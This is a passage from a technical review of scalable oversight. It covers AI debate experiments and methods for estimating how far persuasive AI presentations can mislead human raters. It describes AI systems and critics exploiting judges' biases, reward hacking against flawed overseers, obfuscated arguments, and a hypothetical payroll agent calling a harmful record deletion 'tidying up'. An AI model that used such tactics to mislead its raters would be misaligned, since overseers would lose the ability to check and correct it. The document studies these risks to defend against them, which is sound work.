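| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 5.0 | 21% |

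On these figures, a designer who can accept an error rate of up to 10% after optimisation would need a measured rate between 2% and 5% beforehand.

This is a crude guide. Wen and colleagues' figures cover only wrong answers, and flaws in their training probably made the figures larger. Sabour and colleagues compared manipulative agents with a neutral one that gave honest help, so part of the difference they found comes from losing good advice. With the neutral agent, 32% of participants switched to the best purchase, compared with about 5% with the manipulative ones. Neither team started with raters who were right 95% of the time. Persuasion would change little if raters that accurate can check the facts themselves. But they may have seen only easy questions, in which case their error rate could rise much further than the table suggests.

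## Whether an opposing AI protects the rater

None of the AI systems in these experiments had an opponent pointing out its mistakes. Defenders of debate accept that an AI arguing alone can mislead people, but they expect a second AI with the opposite goal to expose the deception. They care most about how often raters err with an opponent present, and that rate might be far lower than the worst-case error rate without one.

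### What the opponent has to achieve

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei claimed that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honest argument the best way to win. They also proved that debate can settle much harder problems than the judge could check alone, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is always right about small questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell pointed out that real judges have biases that might favour the liar. They proposed testing this with human debaters until AI systems could argue well enough.

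To state the claim precisely, let e(f, g) be the rater's error rate when one debater argues for the wrong answer with presentation f and an honest opponent replies with g. Then:

worst-case error with an opponent = max over f of (min over g of e(f, g))

When the first debater is wrong, the rater's worst-case error rate can't be higher with an opponent than without one, provided the opponent may stay silent. But the opponent also argues when the first debater is right, and can then cause errors. Debate therefore protects raters only if honest replies prevent more errors than dishonest replies cause.

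For an honest reply to work, the opponent has to find the flaw and the rater has to recognise it as one. The Bradley-Terry model shows how strong the reply must be:

P(rater picks the right answer) = σ(m + h − l + c)

Here m is the gap in merit, h and l are the pulls of the honest and dishonest presentations, and c is any bias towards one answer that neither debater can change. In the earlier example, m = 0.85 and l = 1.25 gave a 60% error rate. If c is zero, an honest reply with half the dishonest pull lowers the rate to 44%, and one with equal pull lowers it to 30%, the same as with no persuasion on either side.

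### Experiments with human judges

Early results were discouraging. In two 2022 projects, Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about long stories from the QuALITY collection without giving them full access to the text. Reading other people's arguments for both answers did not significantly improve their accuracy, whether the debate had one turn or two.

Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with the same stories. Their human debaters had read the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

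Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and both people and language models as judges. They made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keep the one that a model rated most convincing. As the debaters got better at winning, the judges became more accurate. In consultancy, stronger advisers won more agreement whether or not they were right, and the judges became less accurate.

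This is the most direct test of the dispute so far, and its result supports debate's defenders, because optimising for persuasion helped the honest side more. But the conditions also favoured the honest side. Software confirmed that quotations came from the story, so a liar could not invent them, and both debaters improved together. A harder test would pit an honest debater against a liar who argues much better.

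In later experiments, judges already held beliefs about the claims before the debate began. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argued for three rounds, and the judges could question them. The results cover 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

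Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known technical developments, such as 3D-printed organs. The debaters had more knowledge than the judges, but no text that the judges couldn't see. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments, including one on debate and one on consultancy.

| Experiment | Debaters' advantage | Before or without help | After debate | After consultancy |
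|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Had read the story | – | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Had read the story | 60% | 88% | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (consultancy) | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | General knowledge | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (consultancy) | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Some of these gains come from access to the text rather than protection from a liar, since judges who have never seen a story will do better once anyone quotes from it. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because half its judges hear only the case for the wrong answer.

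In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one 60% of the time when a lone consultant argued for it. In debates, where the advocate of the wrong answer faced an opponent, such judges switched about 13% of the time. That is a large reduction, but the arguments came from GPT-4o, which was only following instructions to argue and had not been trained to persuade these judges.

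Carro and colleagues' evidence is weaker. Their percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. An opponent can also make a weak judge less accurate. With language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

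### Rhetorical tricks within a debate

If an opponent fully protected raters, a debater would gain nothing from rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each person judged one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most of the debates, one side used a trick: anchoring readers on an early claim, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or arguing at greater length.

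The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, though none was statistically significant by itself. For raters who would otherwise be wrong half the time, a shift of 8.6 points towards the wrong answer multiplies the odds of error by about 1.4. The earlier multipliers for AI systems without an opponent ranged from 2.2 to 5.0, but the tasks differ too much to tell how much of the difference is due to the opponent.

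The opponent in these debates never answered the trick, because Liu and colleagues kept its words the same in every version. An opponent free to respond might have done better. Only 30% of judges who saw a trick correctly identified the side using it. They agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges, but they may have been more careful readers to begin with. The tricks could also have had a larger effect than usual, because the researchers kept only those that had swayed at least one of six language models and had pushed none the other way.

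Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the honest side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories themselves could explain it.

### Confirmation bias and deferring to the model

In most debate experiments, an AI argues for the wrong answer as often as for the right one. People overseeing a real system usually expect it to be right, so they might accept what it tells them. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared oversight methods with simply accepting the AI's answer.

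Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. Bowman's team suggested that methods such as cross-examining the model had helped. But the reanalysis showed that on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and accuracy was highest among people who sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew one and otherwise accepted the model's.

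That strategy can look like good oversight, but it provides no protection on questions the person can't answer. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right about 75% of the rest, together they score 82.5%, even if the person never finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. The message counts are only suggestive, because people may also chat longer about harder questions. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where people had too little time to find the answers themselves.

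In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could all chat with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate. The model answered three of the four questions correctly, so always accepting its answer would have scored 75%. People who only chatted scored significantly worse, at 69%, and those who also read both arguments scored 73%.

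An extended version of the paper (2025) reports an exploratory analysis in which reading both arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong. Those questions matter most for oversight, but when the model is right three-quarters of the time, a benefit on the rest can be hard to see in overall accuracy.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had more time. Each answered 48 questions, seeing GPT-4's answer and then spending about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check, but they scored 73% and the rest scored 74%.

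After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits an existing belief. GPT-4's poor suggestions also contributed. For the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

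An opposing AI might have supplied the contradicting evidence that these people failed to find, but Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debate. They knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than when a leading model simply argued for its own answer.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure here. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything scores well as long as the AI happens to be honest, but gives it no reason to stay honest. They instead measure how much more the judge believes an AI when it argues for the truth:

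score = ln P(judge believes it when it argues for the truth) − ln P(judge believes it when it argues for a falsehood)

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of 0.29, and a judge who believes everything scores zero. Debate did better than every other method tested on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. More persuasive debaters also increased truth's advantage, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

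### Training against the judge

In the experiments with human judges, the debaters were people or models that had not been trained on those judges' verdicts. Researchers have studied such training mainly with language models as judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts. When the model trained alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. When a critic argued against its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not then decline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

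In early runs, however, the critic learned to write ever longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so the opponent was itself misleading the judge. Limiting objections to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

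Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also used language models as judges. They found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 14 of the 20 settings they reviewed, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting a wrong answer, which a good critic should prevent.

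### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even an expert opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. A dishonest debater can split a claim into many steps, at least one of them wrong, so that neither debater can tell where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it is not, but the test does not reveal the factors, which would take an impractical amount of computing to find. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor, which is true of nine of them.

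Bob has to guess which claim is false. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and he guesses again. After four rounds, there is only a one-in-10,000 chance that he has picked the false claim every time. Otherwise, the debate ends on a range that contains no factor, so the rater correctly agrees with Alice and she wins.

The rater has made no mistake, so a more reliable rater would not help. In this example Bob could cite the quick test if the rules allowed it, but many questions have no such test. A designer could reject every argument too long to check in full, but this would also reject long honest arguments and give up the main advantage of debate.

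### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely it is to be true. Alice earns more if his estimate agrees with her.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of them being true or false.
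3. Alice picks one sub-claim to examine further, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach a question a person can judge.

Along the way, Alice gains in proportion to the error in Bob's estimate, but only if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. In the prime example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the whole claim has no chance of being true. Alice can't gain much from this, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a true sub-claim, Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after a second such round it is off by about one.

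Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. How much more computing he needs than Alice depends heavily on q, the number of sub-claims per step, because their bound contains the factor 2³ᵠ. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice must generally split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

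Bob can use the same doubts against an honest argument. If a conclusion needs ten true sub-claims, he can again say that one of them is false, and Alice can show only a small error in any single estimate. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win only if she can answer the sub-claims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of changing:

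chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · ε

This ρ is the sensitivity measure described earlier for Li and colleagues' protocol. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has a ρ of 10, so 10% doubt about each can completely overturn the conclusion. In the earlier example, where two-thirds of published papers support a claim, ρ is about 4, so the same doubt about each paper creates at most about 40% doubt about the claim.

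False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, so the stability condition limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. A true claim that has only fragile arguments will fail. The reward for honesty may also be very small. The guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a debate with d levels, or about 0.001 when ρ and d are both 4, and noise in training could easily hide a signal that small.

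A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability. Nobody has yet shown that debaters trained this way would find the strategies the theorem describes. Like the other formal models of debate, the proof does not cover biased raters.

### Which errors an opponent can remove

An opponent is most useful against omissions. If the payroll agent describes a deletion as tidying up, an opponent can say that the company still needs those records, and the reviewer can check. An opponent can also respond to one-sided wording by describing the same programme by its deaths as well as its survivors, although DeKay's results suggest that hearing both wordings may not cancel the effect. Designers can address some other biases with rules, such as limiting the length of arguments and randomising who speaks first.

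A bias that favours one answer regardless of what the debaters say (c in the formula) is harder to remove, because it remains even when they are equally persuasive. Examples could include trust in an AI's first answer and the feeling that a true but surprising claim must be false.

Strong prior beliefs do not always prevent correction. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, sceptics of mainstream views on COVID-19 improved from 62% to 69%, almost the same gain as other judges. But they started only two points behind, so their scepticism had barely reduced their accuracy on these claims. A harder test would use questions on which most judges start with the same wrong belief. Debaters trained on judges' verdicts could learn to steer towards such questions. Irving's protocol in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore lets a debater overrule a small share of human answers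 instead of having to persuade the judge to change them.

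## How worst-case susceptibility could be estimated or bounded

An opposing AI may lower raters' error rate, but a designer still needs to know how high it can go. Testers can't show raters every possible presentation, so they have to rely on a sample, a search or a restriction on what the AI may show. Most of these methods also need questions whose answers the testers already know, which is why Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on the questions that matter.

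### Random testing

The simplest test draws presentations at random from P, the distribution that the AI will later select from, and shows each one to a rater. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, when every rater has answered correctly:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

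Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it when a side effect never appeared in a trial, because its absence does not show that the drug can't cause it. If none of 1,500 patients had the side effect, as many as one patient in 500 could still be at risk.

Selection makes this test much more expensive. By the likelihood-ratio bound, choosing among N presentations can multiply the error rate by up to N, so the base rate has to be below ε/N. The number of error-free trials needed is:

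n ≈ 3N/ε

The table assumes an error budget of 1% and two minutes per verdict.

| Presentations the AI chooses among | Highest acceptable base rate | Error-free trials needed | Rater time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

The 300,000 trials in the last row would take one full-time rater more than five years. A single error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials, and raters who press the wrong button once in a thousand verdicts would make about 300 errors in 300,000 trials.

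Slips like these don't depend on the wording, so an AI can't exploit them by searching for wordings that cause them. A tester could therefore count misleading wordings instead of wrong verdicts. One rater would read each wording, and more raters would read only those that produced an error. A wording that misleads 60% of raters would fail to mislead the first rater 40% of the time, so the tester would need about 500,000 wordings instead of 300,000. The tester would still learn little about wordings that mislead a smaller share of raters.

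*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about a drug trial that found no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to tests of raters. If the answer key contains the same mistake the raters make, the test will not detect it. And if 100 people give 300,000 verdicts and none of them proves susceptible, up to 3% of the wider pool could still be, because the sample size is only 100.

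The result also applies only to the distribution tested, so the company has to repeat the test after further training.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Engineers use extreme-value theory to plan for floods larger than any on record. The theory shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever the ordinary values look like. A tester could similarly measure raters' susceptibility to 1,000 wordings and use the worst results to predict the worst result among a million.

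Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this approach to predict harmful answers from AI models. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts. They estimated this probability, p, for each prompt and converted it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts tested. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor.

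For raters, p would be the error rate under a particular wording. Suppose that the worst 1% of 1,000 wordings have error rates of at least 10%, and that the very worst has an error rate of 20%. A line through these two points gives:

| Wordings | Error rate under the worst | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 20% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 32% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 46% | Forecast |
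| 1,000,000 | 58% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the probability of a specific harmful sentence were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some misses were much larger, which raised the typical error to a factor of about 50. In a smaller test on complete answers, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 17 percentage points. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to show that error will stay within a 10% budget.

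Human raters would be harder to forecast than models. A model can answer the same prompt hundreds of times without remembering it, but a tester would need a different person for each reading of the same wording. Testing 1,000 wordings with 100 raters each would require 100,000 verdicts. With fewer raters per wording, the highest measured error rates would be misleading. If every wording had a true error rate of 10% and 20 raters read each one, the worst of the 1,000 would probably show an error rate of at least 35%.

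The method also assumes that the rarest wordings continue the pattern of the ones measured. If the "tidying up" wording in the payroll example made up 0.01% of normal use instead of 5%, a sample of 1,000 would miss it 90% of the time. Its 70% error rate could not be predicted from the other four wordings, which have error rates of 3–8%. None of the framing experiments described earlier measured enough wordings precisely enough to show whether human errors follow a smooth curve. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they do not consider adversaries who adapt.

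Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure rare answers that matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the copy, and gave less weight to answers whose probability the alteration had raised more. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing only one wording of a question can be very misleading.

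A tester cannot make a more gullible copy of a human rater, but could alter the model that writes the proposals. If the altered model used every misleading wording at least 1,000 times as often as the original, 300 error-free trials with it would give the same upper limit on the rater's error rate as 300,000 with the original. But the tester would have to know which kinds of wording to make more common, and the test would provide little evidence about other kinds.

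### Paying or training an adversary

Testers can also search for misleading presentations. They choose questions with known answers, reward a person or an AI for getting raters to accept wrong answers, and keep the presentations that work best. They then test those presentations on new raters, because the best of many results is partly luck. If the best presentation misleads 140 of 200 new raters, its error rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64–76%. The worst-case error rate on that question is therefore very likely to be at least 64%.

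Any search gives only a lower bound on worst-case susceptibility. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can cover the wrong kind of input or get stuck before it finds the worst one, and Dai had a similar doubt about human testers.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment in which the researchers knew the overseer's exact flaw. They trained a language model to give clues in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A fixed program guessed words from each clue, and the true score was the number of good words it guessed before its first bad one. The overseer, another short program, estimated this score. One version of the overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it often scored clues too highly.

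The researchers first trained the model to earn a high score from the overseer. They then trained it again with an extra reward for any difference between the flawed overseer's score and a flawless overseer's score. For comparison, they ran a simple search that generated random clues and kept the one with the highest reward. They also gave the overseer two kinds of help. In one, called consultancy, the model listed the words its clue was meant to suggest. In the other, a second model acted as a critic and pointed out bad words that the guesser might pick first.

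| Help for the negligent overseer | Clue-giver | True score, without → with extra reward | Overseer's accuracy, without → with extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trained model | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| None | Simple search | 2.16 → 1.12 | 35% → 14% |
| Consultancy | Trained model | 2.70 → 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| Consultancy | Simple search | 2.16 → 1.09 | 34% → 12% |
| Critic | Trained model | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
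| Critic | Simple search | 3.07 → 3.07 | 100% → 100% |

Without help, the extra reward cut the trained model's true score by more than a third. The overseer's own score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so someone who watched only that score would barely have noticed the change.

The consultancy results show that testing with a single adversary can badly underestimate worst-case susceptibility. A tester who used only the trained model would have measured 67% accuracy, but the simple search reduced it to 12%. The researchers suspect that the search was better at exploiting random quirks in the guessing program.

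The critic protected the negligent overseer because the overseer no longer had to find the bad words itself. But the critic didn't protect a biased overseer that underestimated how strongly a clue suggested some of the bad words, and accuracy fell to 65% against the trained model and 13% against the search. The researchers conclude that studying people's biases in their final judgements is important, because help with finding problems can't correct those biases. One reader added that the game gave the critic no chance to make a persuasive but false objection, so critics may be less reliable elsewhere.

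Testing people this way raises ethical problems. Researchers can't reveal which arguments are deceptive without spoiling the test, so participants have to agree to some deception in advance and learn the truth afterwards. Researchers can use invented cases, such as a fictional payroll fault, and rule out threats and appeals to a participant's personal problems. These limits are reasonable, but they make the adversary weaker than one that ignores them. Participants who know how they were misled may be more careful next time, so each round needs new people. A successful test also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which the company must secure or delete.

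### Simulated raters

An AI model that imitates raters could give millions of verdicts cheaply and without deceiving anyone. It would be most useful if it failed on the same inputs as human raters, but developers usually test such models on ordinary inputs.

The AI judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had passed such checks but were still close to chance in adversarial settings. Their task was to decide whether another model's answer was harmful. Researchers collected 6,642 answers that four models gave under attack, and people labelled each one. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' accuracy was mostly 50–60%. However, people had labelled only answers that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out many easy cases, so the judges would probably do better on a full set of answers.

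In the audit of judges of harmful text, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful. In one comparison, the attack that seemed most successful came last after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. This attack generated many answers and kept those a judge flagged. The audit did not test models of human raters, but they could fail in similar ways. An adversary trained against simulated raters could find wordings that mislead the simulation but not people.

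Using several simulated raters would not necessarily help, because the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. When all the other judges got an answer wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time.

Simulated raters can still help find wordings to test on people, much as Gaziv and colleagues used a network to find their image changes. If a wording misleads new human raters, it gives a valid lower bound on worst-case susceptibility, however the tester found it. But if none of the wordings mislead a simulated rater, people may still have a weakness that the simulation lacks.

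### Fixed menus

A designer who allows only a few presentations can test all of them. Suppose the payroll company lets its agent use 20 templates for one recurring decision, whether to approve a fix that deletes old records. The company shows each template to 400 different raters in a case where they should refuse. This takes 8,000 verdicts, or about 270 hours of rater time at two minutes each.

With 20 templates, there are 20 chances for a bad one to look safe by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each template:

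| Wrong verdicts out of 400 | Upper limit for one template alone | Upper limit after correcting for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 20 | about 7% | about 9% |

To stay within a 10% error budget, the company should keep only templates with at most 23 wrong verdicts. It can then be 95% confident that every remaining template has an error rate below 10%. Unlike the limit from random testing, this limit doesn't grow with the number of drafts the agent considers.

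The guarantee becomes weaker if the company uses the templates for many questions. Suppose each of the 20 templates misleads every rater on a different 5% of questions. Each template then has an average error rate of 5%, but an agent that picked the misleading template for each question could mislead raters every time. The company could prevent this by choosing the template at random, which would keep the error rate at 5%. It could also test each kind of question separately, at greater cost.

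Blanks in the templates cause a similar problem. If each of 20 templates has three blanks with ten possible entries each, the menu grows from 20 presentations to 20,000. The statistical correction only about doubles the number of raters needed per presentation, but there are 1,000 times as many presentations to test. If the agent can write whatever it likes in a blank, the menu no longer limits the presentation. But a very strict menu may exclude a fact that raters need.

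### Agreement across presentations

Economists have a related problem when the way options are presented affects people's choices, because they want to know what people really prefer and have no answer key. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, represent a choice by a set of options, A, and a frame, f, such as the order of names on a ballot. One option clearly beats another if a person chooses it under every frame when offered both.

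Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a similar rule that ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This leaves many pairs unranked, but they prove that the ranking has no cycles. An oversight procedure could likewise accept a proposal only if raters approve it under every presentation tested, and send the rest for further review.

Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst ignore choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions. Doing this is harder in AI oversight because the designer often doesn't know which presentations are manipulative.

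A rater who has already answered a question may not give an independent answer when it appears in new words. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what an analyst can learn when each person sees only one of two frames. Let a be the share who choose an option under the frame that discourages it, and b the share who choose it under the frame that encourages it. Then:

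share who would choose the same under both frames = a + (1 − b)

share of those people who prefer the option = a / (a + 1 − b)

The reasoning is that anyone who chooses the option when the frame discourages it would also choose it when the frame encourages it, and anyone who rejects it despite encouragement would also reject it without encouragement. Goldin and Reck applied this to a company pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. So 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice either way, and 77.7% of those preferred to join.

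The same formulas can be used for earlier examples:

| Choice | Chosen under the discouraging frame | Chosen under the encouraging frame | Would choose the same under both | Of those, prefer the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the pension plan | 49.1% | 85.9% | 63.2% | 77.7% |
| Certain programme, disease problem | 22% | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| Harmful fix, payroll example | 3% | 70% | 33% | 9% |

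In the payroll example, 70% of raters who read the misleading "tidying up" wording choose the harmful fix, but only 9% of the raters whose answer doesn't depend on the wording would choose it. The method therefore gives the right answer even though most raters who read that wording are wrong.

It relies on four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't change which option a person really prefers.
2. Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when a tester assigns frames at random.
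3. People who choose the same option under both frames really prefer it.
4. The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction.

If the fourth assumption fails, an option can win a majority under every frame even though most people prefer another. Suppose 20% of people always choose option A, 40% choose it only under one frame, and 40% choose it only under the other. A then wins 60% of the vote under both frames. But 80% of people change their answer with the frame, and all of them might really prefer B.

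The third assumption is the most serious problem for oversight. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that it fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. If 60% of raters don't know that the payroll company still needs its old records, they may approve the deletion under all five wordings, and the method will count them as reliable supporters of the harmful fix. Agreement can therefore show only that raters' answers are stable across the frames tested, not that they are right.

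People who resist a frame may also differ from those who don't. In the pension data, better-paid employees were less affected by the default and more likely to want to join. Among unaffected employees, 77.7% wanted to join. Goldin and Reck estimated the share among affected employees at about 56% under one model and 71% under another. A company should likewise be careful about assuming that its most consistent raters are representative of the rest.

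Disagreement is more informative because it gives a lower bound on error even when nobody knows the right answer. In the payroll example, the worst-case error rate is at least 70% if the fix is harmful and at least 97% if it isn't. More generally, the worst-case error rate is at least the difference in approval between any two wordings of the same question. A company could use this to find questions on which its raters are highly susceptible, including questions it can't check any other way.

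### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Type of bound | Main assumptions | Approximate cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Known answers; independent draws from the distribution the AI will select from | 300,000 verdicts for a 1% budget and best-of-1,000 | The AI writes differently after the test |
| Tail extrapolation | Forecast, not a bound | Known answers; rare wordings continue the measured pattern | 100,000 verdicts for 1,000 wordings | A rare kind of wording is missing from the sample |
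| Adversarial testing | Lower bound | Known answers; new raters confirm the result | Hundreds of verdicts to confirm one wording, plus the search | A stronger adversary finds something worse |
| Fixed menu | Upper bound for the menu, 95% confidence | Known answers; the AI can't change the templates or match them to questions | 8,000 verdicts for 20 templates and one kind of question | Free text, or templates that fail on different questions |
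| Agreement across presentations | Lower bound from disagreement, none from agreement | Random assignment to presentations; inferring preferences needs the other three assumptions too | Hundreds of verdicts per question | Raters make the same mistake under every presentation |

Random testing can give an upper bound on the search-limited worst case, and adversarial testing can give a lower bound. Suppose a company runs 3,000 random trials without an error, which puts the base rate below 0.1%. An agent that chooses among 100 drafts can then cause an error rate of at most 10%. If an adversary choosing among 100 drafts from the same writer misleads raters 2% of the time, the search-limited worst case is between about 2% and 10%. More random trials or a better adversary could narrow this range.
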